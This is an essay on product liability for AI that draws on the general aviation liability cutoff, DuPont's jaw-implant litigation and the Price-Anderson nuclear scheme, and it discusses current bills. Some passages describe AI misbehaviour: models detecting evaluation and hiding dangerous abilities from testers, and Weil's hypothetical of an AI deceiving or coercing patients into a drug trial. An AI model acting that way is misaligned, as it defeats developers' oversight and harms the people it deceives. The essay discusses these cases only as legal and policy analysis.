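Light aircraft contrast most clearly with AI because they fly for decades. Cessna, Beech and Piper had been making planes since the late 1920s and early 1930s, and before 1994 people could sue them over any plane they had ever built. The industry's product liability costs rose from $24 million in 1978 to more than $200 million in 1992, according to Rodriguez.

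Cessna stopped making piston-engine planes in 1986. Over the next eight years it spent almost $25 million a year defending lawsuits, about as much as it had once spent on research and development. At least one suit involved a 47-year-old plane. Beech reviewed 203 crashes that federal investigators had examined and found that the investigators had blamed none of them on Beech's design or manufacturing. It still spent an average of $530,000 defending each claim.

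Cessna's experience also shows why this kind of liability differs from the *rH* in the formula. Lawsuits over old planes continued after Cessna stopped production, so it could not escape that liability by making fewer new planes. Those lawsuits could still affect production by draining cash, and each new plane added decades of possible claims.

The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 bars most lawsuits against the makers of small aircraft once a plane is 18 years old. A new part starts its own 18-year period. People on the ground and patients on medical flights can still sue, and makers lose the protection if they concealed relevant safety information from the FAA.

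Lawsuits against aircraft manufacturers fell sharply. One manufacturer defended about 900 in the early 1980s and 80 in 2001. Cessna opened a new factory in 1996, and American shipments tripled from 928 aircraft in 1994 to 2,816 in 2000, according to *General Aviation* (2001), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office.

The experts GAO consulted rated the Act as the most important cause of the recovery in manufacturing, but they also credited a strong economy and new shared-ownership schemes for business aircraft. They attributed the earlier slump to several causes too, including recessions and declining interest in flying. Most of the slump came before Cessna closed its production lines. Deliveries fell from nearly 18,000 in 1979 to about 2,500 in 1985, according to AIN's *Remembering GARA* (2024).

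Other results were less impressive. Supporters of the Act had blamed lawsuits for adding $70,000 to $100,000 to the price of a new plane, yet the average price of a piston aircraft rose by 25 percent after inflation between 1994 and 1999. AOPA's *Aircraft market steady in 2025* puts that year's deliveries at 3,230 airplanes, still less than a fifth of the 1978 figure. Delivery figures also measure production rather than invention. Cessna's new planes had better engines and warning systems, but their basic design was familiar.

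Liability may also have made flying more dangerous by keeping old planes in use. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, estimate that the ageing of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 percent between 1981 and 2000. They attribute a 90 percent fall in sales of new planes to liability costs, which is hard to reconcile with the other causes that GAO's experts named. The mechanism is still relevant to AI, because people go on using an old model if fear of lawsuits delays a safer one.

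### What owners did when they could no longer sue

The Act also let economists study how users behave when they lose the right to sue. Usually a change in liability affects both the maker's design and the user's care, so researchers cannot separate the two effects. But the makers had designed these planes at least 18 years earlier and could do little to change them, so any sudden change in accidents when the right to sue ended probably came from owners and pilots.

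In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, Helland and Tabarrok (2012) found that a plane became less likely to have an accident once its maker was no longer liable. Tabarrok's summary on Marginal Revolution, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), puts the reduction at about 13.6 percent.

To test this, *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2008), a working paper by Helland and Tabarrok, followed a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003. They compared older and younger planes before and after the Act and estimated an 11 percent fall in accidents. They got almost the same figure from planes that turned 18 after the Act. The effect disappeared when they pretended that Congress had passed the law in 1987. A narrower comparison of 17- and 19-year-old planes suggested a 15 percent fall, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

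Pilots of planes without coverage were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. Owners also retired old planes sooner, and night flying fell by about two-thirds from an already low level. Part of the gain in safety therefore came from flying less, which is a loss for people who want to fly.

This is good evidence that users respond to liability, but it fits only some uses of AI. A careless pilot may die in the crash, so losing the right to sue gives the pilot a strong reason to be careful. Someone who takes medical advice from a chatbot also risks being harmed, but when a user's AI agent damages a stranger's computer, the stranger bears the loss. Removing the developer's liability in that case denies the stranger compensation from the developer without making the user more careful, unless the stranger can sue the user.

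### Which AI models have a tail

Once a developer retires a hosted model, the model cannot injure anyone else, and the remaining claims concern harm already done. The developer's liability then depends mainly on its recent products, much as in the formula, so an 18-year limit would do almost nothing for the developer.

Copies of an open-weight model can last as long as people keep them. Like Cessna, the developer may face claims over an old product it no longer controls. But Congress had a reason for the 18-year limit that does not apply to these copies. The FAA approves aircraft designs, mechanics inspect the planes every year, and a serious design defect will probably appear within 18 years. Nobody inspects downloaded models in this way. Users alter them, and a new method of misuse can make a copy dangerous long after its release.

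Aircraft accidents are also much better documented than injuries involving AI. Helland and Tabarrok could match a national register of aircraft with federal accident reports, which listed 1,778 accidents among the relevant planes in 1993. There is no comparable register of injuries for AI models, even though a popular chatbot can hold more conversations in a week than a plane makes flights in its lifetime. Records from one year may also not apply to the next year's model.

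Insurers can estimate a product's claim rate less precisely when the product changes every year. If a model causes ten claims in its only year of use, the true yearly rate could plausibly be from about 5 to 18. If an unchanged product causes 100 claims over ten years, the range narrows to about 8 to 12 a year. Courts have a similar difficulty estimating damages for injuries whose long-term effects nobody has yet observed.

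### Whether liability makes developers look for danger

With so few accident records, people depend heavily on developers to study their own models. Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992) analyses when liability encourages such research. As Bajtelsmit and Thistle summarize it in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (2014), Shavell found that without insurance, strict liability leads a company to gather the right amount of information, while the effect of a negligence rule depends on its details.

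A company that pays for all the harm its product causes saves money whenever information helps it prevent some of that harm. Under negligence, a developer's incentive to look for faults depends largely on how courts treat ignorance. If courts excuse a developer that did not know about a fault, it can avoid liability by not looking, but if they treat the failure to look as careless, it has a reason to investigate.

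Ramakrishnan argues that real lawsuits often push developers the other way. A company's own tests can help victims prove that its product injured them. They can also show that the company knew of the danger, which exposes it to punitive damages. He thinks strict liability would not solve this, because juries can still punish a company for what it knew.

Shavell and Ramakrishnan reach different conclusions partly because they make different assumptions about proof. Suppose a product has a 10 percent chance of containing a fault that will cause $100 million of harm. A safeguard costs $5 million and prevents half the harm. A free study would reveal whether the fault exists, and the product is profitable enough that the developer would sell it either way. The table gives the developer's expected cost, including the safeguard when it is worth installing.

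| What victims can prove | Cost without study | Cost with study | Developer's gain from studying |
|---|---|---|---|
| They always win | $10 million | $5.5 million | $4.5 million |
| They win 20% of the time without a study and 80% with one | $2 million | $4.5 million | −$2.5 million |
| The law requires records, so they win 80% of the time either way | $8 million | $4.5 million | $3.5 million |
| They cannot use the study in court, so they win 20% of the time either way | $2 million | $1.5 million | $0.5 million |

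The first row corresponds to Shavell's case, in which the developer gains as much from the study as the public does. In the second row, the study would still save the public $4.5 million, but it would cost the developer $2.5 million because it helps victims win, so a self-interested developer would rather not know the results.

The last two rows show two possible remedies. A duty to keep test results and records of use removes the advantage of ignorance and helps victims recover. Keeping voluntary studies out of court also makes research worthwhile, but it leaves most victims without compensation. A narrower protection could stop juries from using a voluntary study to justify punitive damages while still letting victims use it to prove their case.

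Under the aircraft law's version of this bargain, makers keep their protection only if they are honest with the regulator. Bell Helicopter had withheld information about at least five military crashes involving the same part that failed in a civilian helicopter, and a California court held that the 18-year limit did not block the lawsuit. AI developers could get liability limits on similar terms, but somebody would need the authority and expertise to receive their reports.

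Ramakrishnan also considers extra damages for developers that failed to investigate or disclose harm. In the second row, damages for skipping the study would have to be 2.25 times the victims' losses to make doing the study equally attractive. This penalty works only if some victims discover what happened and win their cases.

Lawsuits can also reveal information, as Sharkey expects. Under negligence, victims have a reason to investigate how a company tested its product, and Ramakrishnan cites research showing that plaintiffs' lawyers have helped cause car recalls. Other companies may also learn from a negligence ruling what precautions a court expects. This information helps after an injury has led to a lawsuit, but it does not replace a developer's own search for faults before release.

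How a developer releases a model also affects the evidence. A hosted service can keep logs that show which model a criminal used, but the developer has no such logs for a downloaded model, so victims may be unable to connect it to their injury. Liability can therefore reward a developer for choosing the release method that gives it less control. Ramakrishnan notes that negligence partly offsets this, because a court may find that choice careless.

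### How speed changes the older estimates

The aircraft slump is weak evidence about hosted AI, because developers of hosted models do not have decades of old products to defend. It is more relevant to open-weight developers, provided courts hold them responsible for old copies. Viscusi and Moore's estimate is also harder to use, because insurance costs are less informative when insurers have only a year of claims for each product.

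Device makers postponed launches while litigation lasted. A seven-year pause would leave an AI developer far behind its competitors, so any pauses in AI will probably be shorter. Caps on damages took five or six years to show an effect on patents. An AI company might replace its models several times in that period, which would make a similar effect difficult to separate from everything else that had changed.

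Developers can update AI products quickly, which strengthens the case for applying the CT scanner results to them. Patients benefited from safer scanners only as hospitals upgraded or replaced their equipment, whereas a developer can deliver a safer hosted model to all its customers at once. The comparison is strongest for faults that are already public, as the radiation overdoses were, and that developers know how to fix.

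## General-purpose models and uses that cannot be foreseen

A developer can fix a hosted model quickly once it learns of a fault, but may not know what people use the model for. Makers of industrial materials have long had the same problem. DuPont sold polymers, such as plastics, to the car, electrical and textile industries. A tiny amount went into medical implants. When one of those implants failed, the lawsuits left the whole American implant industry short of materials. Of the older cases that economists have measured, this is the closest to a general-purpose model that thousands of businesses build on.

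### DuPont and the jaw implants

In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American maker of implants for the joint that connects the jaw to the skull. The FDA approved its implant in 1983, and oral surgeons soon regarded it as the best available. Several years later, surgeons began to find that implants were breaking apart and patients were losing bone. In January 1990 the FDA told Vitek to warn surgeons not to use any more of them, and in June Vitek filed for bankruptcy.

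Patients then sued DuPont, whose material in each implant was worth about five cents. Galasso and Luo count 651 lawsuits, involving 1,605 patients and their spouses in more than 40 states. DuPont, which had earned a few thousand dollars from the jaw implants, won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

DuPont had expected the component-supplier rule to protect it, since the material itself was sound. The rule is based on the idea that a supplier with customers in many industries cannot know enough about each use to foresee and prevent the hazards. Since the 1950s DuPont had also told implant makers that its materials were not made for medical use and that the makers must rely on their own medical judgment. The rule helped DuPont win, but the company still bore the cost of defending itself, which is part of *H* in Galasso and Luo's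 formula.

In the same years, patients with silicone breast implants sued other suppliers, including General Electric and Union Carbide. DuPont stopped selling materials for implants that stay in the body for more than 30 days. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60 percent of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers and gave fear of lawsuits as the main reason. Many of those that stayed required buyers to promise to cover the suppliers' liability costs and to prove that they had the insurance and assets to do so.

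Suppliers lost almost no revenue by leaving the implant market, because they sold implant makers about $1 worth of polymers for every $20,000 worth they sold to other industries.

### What the shortage did to invention

Galasso and Luo used these events to study how liability affects a supplier's customers. They searched the text of American medical device patents filed from 1985 to 1995 to find those involving implants. They then compared the change in patenting after 1990 in implant technologies with the change in other devices. They left out jaw and breast implants because companies had obvious reasons to abandon those.

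In the 2019 draft of the study, implant patents fell by an estimated 36 percent relative to other device patents. The two groups followed similar trends until 1990, when a gap opened that widened as more suppliers withdrew. The relative decline appeared among both large and small firms and among patents of both high and low value. FDA approvals for implants also fell relative to those for other devices.

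Galasso and Luo compared American implant makers with foreign ones, which faced similar demand and similar lawsuits but could more easily buy materials abroad. Implant patenting by American firms fell relative to that of foreign firms. This points to the shortage of materials as the cause, rather than surgeons and patients losing confidence in implants or implant makers fearing lawsuits against themselves. Some companies may have moved researchers from implants to other devices, which would exaggerate the gap, but Galasso and Luo judge this effect to be small.

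Polymer patents did not fall significantly, even at DuPont. A simple model in the 2019 draft explains why. Suppose the implant maker that values a polymer most would pay 1 for a unit after covering its own development costs, and the other makers' valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The polymer costs nothing to produce, but each unit sold for implants exposes the supplier to an expected liability of *l*. At a price *p*, a share 1 − *p* of the implant makers buy, so the supplier's profit from them is

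(p − l)(1 − p)

The supplier's best price is (1 + *l*)/2. Without liability, the price is 0.5 and half the implant makers buy. If *l* is 0.6, the price is 0.8 and only a fifth buy. Once *l* reaches 1, no implant maker would pay enough, so the supplier stops selling to them. It still sells to carmakers, and those sales pay for its polymer research.

Liability can therefore suppress invention among a supplier's customers while the supplier's own research continues unchanged. If something similar happened in AI, economists who looked only at developers' research spending would miss it. They would need to study the clinics, schools and small software firms that build on the developers' models.

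In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which exempts suppliers from liability if they take no part in designing, making, testing or distributing the implants. Implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later but did not rise above its old level relative to other devices, which suggests that the missing inventions were lost rather than postponed. Galasso and Luo present the recovery only as an illustration, and much else could have changed by then. They estimate that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting the injuries they might have caused.

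### How far a model resembles a polymer

Galasso and Luo expect suppliers to restrict sales when harm is hard to predict and many customers are small firms that would go bankrupt if sued. They name AI as a natural setting for this.

Suppose small clinics use a developer's model to interpret an uncommon blood test. The developer earns $20,000 a year from this use but faces $50,000 in expected liability, including legal defense costs. It will stop allowing the use, even if patients gain $500,000 a year from better diagnoses. In principle, the clinics could pay more or accept the risk themselves. But Galasso and Luo point out that polymer suppliers sold too little to their many small buyers to have much reason to negotiate complicated contracts with them, and that after Vitek's bankruptcy, suppliers and buyers would have struggled to agree on how large the risk was.

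AI developers depend more than polymer suppliers do on uses they did not choose. DuPont could stop supplying material for implants with little effect on its business, but a company that sells general-purpose models earns most of its revenue from such uses and cannot give them all up. It can still give up a narrow one, like the blood test, so liability most threatens uses that matter a lot to a few people.

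DuPont also knew which customers made permanent implants and could refuse to sell to them while still supplying its other customers. An AI developer often cannot tell a dangerous use from a harmless one because, for example, a nurse, a novelist and a poisoner may all ask about lethal doses.

Suppose questions of this kind bring the developer $1 million a year. Dangerous users account for 2 percent of the revenue and all of the $1.5 million in expected liability. The table shows what the developer earns if it answers everyone, refuses everyone, or uses a free but imperfect filter that blocks 90 percent of dangerous requests and 10 percent of harmless ones.

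| Developer's choice | Revenue | Expected liability | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everyone | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 | −$500,000 |
| Refuse everyone | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Use the imperfect filter | $884,000 | $150,000 | $734,000 |
| Block only dangerous users | $980,000 | $0 | $980,000 |

Without a filter, the developer refuses everyone, and 98 percent of the business it loses is harmless. A filter lets most harmless users keep their access. Liability also gives the developer a reason to improve the filter, since a perfect one would be worth another $246,000 a year.

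DuPont had no equivalent of the filter because it could not monitor or change a polymer after shipping it, whereas the developer of a hosted model can do both. In their chapter on AI, Galasso and Luo note that it may be more efficient for producers to take the precautions if they can cheaply detect dangerous behaviour by users. Galasso and Luo would keep users liable where monitoring is impractical.

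Developers can also limit access by user or by topic, whereas polymer suppliers could only sell or refuse to sell. Ramakrishnan cites an OpenAI programme in which users verify their identity to do higher-risk cybersecurity work. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had a less capable model answer questions on some sensitive topics.

An open-weight model is more like a polymer. But DuPont could at least stop supplying new material, while a developer cannot recall copies already downloaded.

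The implant result therefore applies best to specialized uses that are easy to recognize, bring in little money and involve customers who could not pay for the harm from an accident. It is a poor guide to popular uses of hosted models, because developers can make those uses safer and have an incentive to do so.

### What a developer can foresee

Under negligence, a company usually has to pay only for kinds of harm that a careful company would have foreseen. It can be liable even if it did not predict the exact events. The developer behind the pharmacy's chatbot had never heard of the boy who received an adult dose, but it could foresee that a model answering medical questions might get a dose wrong.

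Ramakrishnan argues that the developer of a general-purpose model has a much harder time foreseeing harm than a company whose model only steers cars, which can concentrate on the ways a car might hurt someone. The range of possible uses and modifications also makes the risks hard to insure. Similar worries have influenced courts in cases about component suppliers. In *O'Neil v. Crane* (2012), California's highest court refused to hold the maker of a component that was not itself defective liable for dangers in other companies' products. The court doubted that manufacturers could insure against unknowable hazards in every product that might be used with theirs.

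The argument is weaker for broad categories of harm. Leading developers have publicly promised to guard against severe misuse, so they can foresee that someone might use a model for hacking. They have more trouble knowing what a particular model can do and how often it will cause harm. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often detect when someone is testing them, so a developer could miss a dangerous ability before release. Ramakrishnan adds that people sometimes discover the best way to draw out an ability only after a model is public. Even for harms that are already common, such as AI-assisted scams, Bengio and colleagues find little systematic data on their frequency or severity.

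A court can decide that fraud was foreseeable without knowing how common it is, but a developer or its insurer needs to know the rate to set a price or decide whether to allow a use.

The component-supplier rule would give AI developers only partial protection. If the model itself gets doses wrong, the component is defective and the rule does not protect the developer. If the model was accurate until the pharmacy fine-tuned it badly, the developer has a strong defence. The case is harder when a model makes occasional mistakes that are harmless in an email but dangerous in a prescription. DuPont was in a similar position because its polymer was suitable for many products but not for jaw implants. It warned its customers of this, and an AI developer could do the same. The warning would be less convincing if the developer also advertised its model for medical use.

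### Misuse and benefits that developers do not collect

Ramakrishnan considers it implausible to hold developers strictly liable whenever someone misuses a model. He imagines one model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a digital wallet and steal the money, and another that sends email so efficiently that a criminal can spread malicious software to many more computers. A general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay in both cases simply for having released a useful product.

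American courts are cautious even about negligence claims against companies that sell ordinary products to people who misuse them. They have ruled, for example, that car dealers have no duty to check whether a customer has a valid driving licence. They have also generally declined to treat selling a dangerous item, such as a gun, as an abnormally dangerous activity, because the danger comes from how the buyer uses it.

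Ramakrishnan still thinks developers should sometimes be liable. He rejects the view, which he attributes to some people in the AI industry, that only companies applying a model to a particular purpose should be. For example, a developer might be negligent if it failed to install readily available monitoring that would have detected a user in severe distress. The comparison with car dealers should not excuse developers completely, because the developer of a hosted model can monitor conversations, while a car dealer cannot ride along with its customers.

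His main objection to strict liability, which he illustrates with medicine doses, is that developers would pay for all of the harm but collect only part of the benefit. This objection also applies to misuse. Suppose users ask a model to write code that tests websites for security flaws, and the developer earns $1 per request. One user in a thousand turns the code into an attack that does $10,000 of harm, so the expected harm is $10 per request. The code also makes the websites' customers safer, which is worth an average of $30 per request to them, but they pay the developer nothing.

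The public gains if the model answers, but a strictly liable developer loses $9 on each answer, so it makes the model refuse. Under negligence, the developer could let the model answer if it expected a court to find that justified.

Weil replies that the government should subsidize such benefits directly. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not help, because each answer would still cost the developer $9 even if the government gave it $100 million. The government would have to pay at least $9 for each answer of this kind, and then work out the right amount for countless other kinds. This is a serious problem for Weil's proposal, because the government can target a subsidy well when it knows which product it wants, but a general-purpose model involves many small decisions about what to answer.

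The implant case supports Ramakrishnan's concern about uncollected benefits, since DuPont earned five cents from a device that could have been worth thousands of dollars to a patient. But it also shows that rejecting strict liability is not enough, because suppliers left the market even though DuPont won its trials. Ramakrishnan accepts that legal costs and mistaken verdicts can discourage useful work under negligence too. He suggests that judges may need to screen many misuse claims closely and dismiss weak ones early. When a use earns the developer very little, how quickly courts dismiss weak cases may matter as much as the liability rule.

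### When the user cannot pay

Weil does not want strict liability for every misuse either. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, a podcast interview, he separates three kinds of failure:

- **Alignment failure.** The model could have done what the user wanted but pursued a different goal, or used methods the user would have rejected. If this injures someone other than the user, Weil would hold the developer strictly liable for foreseeable harm, with a broad idea of what is foreseeable.
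- **Capability failure.** The model tried to do the right thing and made a mistake. Weil would not make a developer pay for every crash or missed diagnosis, because human drivers and doctors do not pay for every one of theirs.
- **Misuse.** The user wanted to cause harm. Weil thinks developers should be liable in some of these cases but not all.

This brings him closer to Ramakrishnan than their general positions suggest. If a model clearly malfunctions, for example by stealing a stranger's property, Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer without further proof that the developer was negligent. He also considers requiring the developer to prove it was careful. The developer could still win under Ramakrishnan's approach, but the victim would not have to identify the exact step the developer missed.

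Neither approach fully deals with a criminal who has no money. Suppose a thief uses a model to steal $100,000 and spends it all. The Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design makes the developer strictly liable only if neither the user nor a company that modified the model intended the harm or could reasonably have foreseen it. The thief intended it, so to recover money from the developer, the victim would have to prove negligence. This protects developers from paying for every crime. But a thief with no money has little to fear from a lawsuit, so of those who could have prevented the theft, liability may be able to influence only the developer.

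The bill's test could also have the odd effect of ending a developer's strict liability for a fault once the fault becomes well known. If AI agents began stealing identities to make money, users could not foresee it at first, and the developer would be strictly liable. After enough news coverage, a court might decide that users should have expected the thefts, and strict liability would no longer apply. The victim could still cite that coverage to argue that the developer was negligent.

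### Tracing the harm

A victim also has to show that the model made a difference. Causation was simple to show for Vitek's patients, because everyone knew who had made the implant and who had supplied the material. It is much harder to show when a model merely helps someone do what they might have done anyway.

Suppose a fraudster uses a model to write emails, and 5 of every 100 people who receive one lose money. Without the model, 3 would have. The model caused two of the five losses, but nobody can tell which two. Civil courts usually require a victim to prove that the model more likely than not caused the loss, and each victim can show only a 40 percent chance that it did, so all five lose their cases and the developer pays nothing.

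If only 2 people in 100 would have lost money without the model, the chance that the model caused a given victim's loss rises to 60 percent. All five victims can now win, and the developer pays for five losses even though it caused only three. A small change in a number that people can rarely measure could move the developer's liability from too little to too much.

Courts also refuse claims when the link between an action and an injury is too remote. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, gives the example of a developer that publishes details of its model and training. Other companies use the details to catch up, the leading companies rush to stay ahead, and one of them releases a system that hurts someone. Weil thinks it would be neither feasible nor appropriate to make the first developer pay. He also doubts that people could sue successfully over AI misinformation or interference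 in elections.

These difficulties make it risky to apply findings about medical devices to the misuse of AI models. When few victims can trace their losses to a model, even a strict rule would do little to discourage useful products or encourage better safeguards.

### Different rules for different uses

One response to open-ended uses is to have more than one liability rule. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, note that over the centuries tort law has moved from many specialized rules toward a nearly uniform standard of care. They think AI calls for varied rules again. Depending on the use and the type of harm, courts might apply negligence, product liability or strict liability, or legislatures might create something new. They reject treating all AI as a product or all of it as a service, and they reject giving all of it an immunity like that of online platforms.

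Abraham and Sharkey also think people exaggerate the problem that nobody can see how a model reached a decision. A court can ask whether the company acted reasonably, or whether a safer design was available, without working out what happened inside the model.

Abraham and Sharkey's approach suits the older evidence, which varies by industry and by who pays. The 1998 act covered a single use of polymers and left the rest of the law unchanged. A legislature that followed their approach could consult the medical device studies for a rule on medical chatbots, but would have no reason to rely on those studies for a rule on software agents.

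The approach is easier to apply to deployers than to developers. A pharmacy knows its chatbot gives advice about medicines, but a single conversation with a general chatbot may move from loneliness to sleeping pills to the law on prescriptions, and three rules might apply. If the developer cannot separate these uses, it may have to restrict them all to suit the strictest rule. Ramakrishnan would leave more of this adjustment to negligence law, because judges can narrow a company's duty of care for particular kinds of cases without first sorting every use into a category.

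### How two bills divide responsibility

Two recent proposals would apply product liability to AI and set out who pays when several companies are involved. The *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, a Senate bill from Durbin and Hawley, would let people sue developers in federal court over defective designs and missing warnings. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* is a model bill for state legislatures, published in July 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. It covers only highly capable general-purpose models, whereas the Senate bill defines AI broadly enough to include much simpler software.

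The table applies both bills to the pharmacy's chatbot.

| What happened | Durbin and Hawley's bill | Future of Life Institute's bill |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's model was defective, and the pharmacy did not change it | The developer pays, and the court dismisses the pharmacy from the case if the developer is present and solvent | The developer pays, and so may the pharmacy if its conduct was also a direct enough cause |
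| The pharmacy's fine-tuning caused the error | The pharmacy counts as a developer if it changed the model substantially | The developer still counts as the manufacturer unless it proves that the change was major, unforeseeable and the cause of the harm |
| The developer is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach | The pharmacy owes whatever the developer would have owed | The pharmacy pays only if its conduct was a direct enough cause |
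| A user deliberately misused the model | The user counts as a developer | The developer may also pay if weak safeguards made the model defective |

The two proposals differ mainly in who is responsible for a modified model. Durbin and Hawley would shift responsibility to a company that makes a substantial change. The institute would usually leave it with the original developer. Its bill excuses the developer for some changes, but not for routine fine-tuning or for changes the developer should have known its release would make possible. People commonly remove the safeguards from downloaded models, so an open-weight developer could rarely use this exception.

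Under the institute's bill, a model's outputs also count as part of the product whether or not anyone foresaw them. A victim would still have to show that the model was defective, so developers would not be liable for every unforeseen harm. When judging safeguards against misuse, a court would ask whether they were reasonably robust against foreseeable attempts to get around them. Foreseeability would therefore still matter for the safeguards, though not for the particular output. The bill would help victims trace harm by requiring developers to keep logs and test results for six years. If a developer could not produce them, the court could assume that they would have counted against the developer.

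Both bills move in the opposite direction from the 1998 act, which protected suppliers. The difference makes sense because a polymer supplier could do little to make a jaw implant safer, while an AI developer shapes how its model behaves and can often monitor its use. Exempting AI developers in the same way would also leave many victims with only a bankrupt startup to sue.

But the institute's bill would void any contract that requires another company to indemnify the developer, and such contracts were one of the ways polymer suppliers managed to stay in the implant market. A developer could still ask a court to make other liable companies pay their share, but this is worthless if they are bankrupt. It could also still require its customers to carry insurance, although a small clinic may not find an insurer. For the clinics with the uncommon blood test, the bill could make the developer more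 likely to withdraw.

Durbin and Hawley's bill creates a different risk for small deployers. Patients sued DuPont, a supplier, because the manufacturer had gone bankrupt. Under this bill, a small deployer could be liable in place of a missing supplier. A startup that builds on a foreign open-weight model could owe everything the model's developer would have owed, with little hope of recovering the money. This would give the startup a strong reason to choose a model from a solvent American developer, even if the open-weight model were cheaper and just as safe.

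## Harms too large for any company to pay

Durbin and Hawley's bill and the Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would both have another company pay when the first one can't, but no company could pay for a large enough disaster.

The older estimates come from industries where injuries happen one at a time, so they do not cover harms too large for a company to pay. A device maker whose implant hurts another thousand patients can expect another thousand claims, so it saves money by preventing those injuries. Once a single accident costs more than everything the company owns, preventing further injuries no longer saves it money.

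Suppose a developer with $200 billion of assets runs a 1 in 100,000 risk each year of causing a disaster that does $10 trillion of harm. US agencies value a life at around $10 million, according to the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, so this harm is equivalent to roughly a million deaths. The public's expected loss is $100 million a year. The developer can lose only its $200 billion, so its expected loss is $2 million a year, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention.

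This accident would bankrupt even the richest developers, and a much smaller one would bankrupt a startup. Insurance would not help much. Weil says in the interview that policies tend to cover at most around $10 billion, enough to compensate for about 1,000 deaths.

### How nuclear power shares the cost

Nuclear power is the main older industry that has had to plan for an accident its companies could not pay for. In the 1950s, many people believed nobody would build commercial reactors without a limit on liability, and Congress set one in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Reactor owners take on all liability to the public, so their suppliers avoid the kind of lawsuits that DuPont faced. After a severe release of radiation, owners must also give up most of their legal defences. In return, the Act caps what they owe. The table uses figures from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson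 Act* (2025).

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurers of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Pooled payments | The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme, in equal shares | Up to $158 million per reactor, or $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners | 5 percent more, for a total of about $16.3 billion with the other layers |
| Anything above the cap | Congress decides | No set amount |

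Victims might wait a long time for the pooled money. No reactor's owner has to pay more than $24.7 million a year, so collecting the full second layer would take more than six years.

No American accident has reached the second layer. The most expensive, at Three Mile Island in 1979, led to about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Damage to the public from the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan has exceeded $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the American limit for a similar accident, with three reactors at one site, would be $47.8 billion.

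The Congressional Research Service calls the liability limits crucial to establishing the industry, and nuclear companies still say they would not build new reactors without them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) says the scheme gave private insurers the confidence to enter the market, and that this gave utilities the cover they needed to invest. These accounts of the history are plausible, but nobody can test them as Galasso and Luo tested damage caps, because the Act covered the whole industry and left no unprotected reactors for comparison. The cap did not keep the industry growing once safety regulation tightened. Critics also regard the cap as a subsidy. If they are right, some of the investment it attracted may not have been worth its full cost to the public.

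*Underwriting the Agent Economy* also notes that the scheme has earned the government modest net revenue. That is weak evidence that the government charged enough, because anyone who sells cover against a very rare disaster will make money in almost every year until the disaster happens.

The effect on safety is just as hard to isolate. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, says the nuclear industry's insurers have specialist engineers inspect plants regularly. Plant owners who insure through the industry's mutual company must also join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's self-regulatory body. The institute once sent a utility's board and the federal regulator warnings that managers had ignored, and the chief executive lost his job. But federal regulators supervised the same plants throughout, and Trout lists the threat of their intervention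 among the reasons self-regulation worked.

Because of the cap, a careless owner has little to fear from victims' claims. The owner of a single reactor would pay at most $165.9 million into the pool after its own accident, which is about 1 percent of the total and the same amount every careful owner would pay. It would also lose its plant and have to clean up the site, which may be a stronger reason for care than any lawsuit.

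### Would the nuclear model suit AI?

Trout, an independent researcher, thinks a version of it would. He would make developers strictly liable for events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have, make nobody else liable for them, cap the amount and require insurance. A cap need not make developers careless, because bankruptcy already limits what a company can lose. If the cap is higher than a developer's assets and the developer must insure up to it, the developer has more at stake than it would without the scheme. Trout doubts that a cap far above $200 billion would make anyone more careful, and expects it would only make developers do less.

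Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, rejects the nuclear model for AI. He argues that a cap makes sense only if liability is meant to compensate victims rather than prevent catastrophes, and that regulators know how to make reactors safe but not very capable AI systems. His first point is right about the American cap, which leaves each reactor owner with a small share of the damages, but it is less convincing against a cap set higher than a developer could pay. A more immediate problem for Trout is that insurers who stop at about $10 billion cannot cover developers up to $200 billion.

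AI companies could pool their own money instead. A proposal on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2025) would make leading developers jointly liable for catastrophic damages that exceed what one of them can pay. If five developers each had $200 billion, the pool would hold $1 trillion, and their combined expected loss from the $10 trillion disaster would rise from $2 million a year to $10 million. Each would have a reason to care how safely its rivals operate. But the pool would cover only a tenth of the harm, and a careless developer could leave the other four to pay most of the bill. Nuclear operators limit that problem by inspecting one another's plants. AI developers compete to build the same products, so they have more reason to refuse inspections by rivals.

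### Charging for the disaster that did not happen

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes making companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one occurs. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a dangerous drug. It cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces some into joining, and several become ill and sue. The company can afford to compensate them. But a system that behaves this way might have done something far worse, and Weil would add punitive damages for that risk. Current American law reserves punitive damages for malice or recklessness. Weil would remove that requirement for these cases and put part of the punitive damages into a fund for AI safety.

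In the example, the developer should expect to pay $100 million a year for its 1 in 100,000 risk. If a payable case linked to that risk occurs once in 20 years, the developer has to pay 20 years' worth, or $2 billion, in that case. The rarer such cases are, the more the developer must pay in each one.

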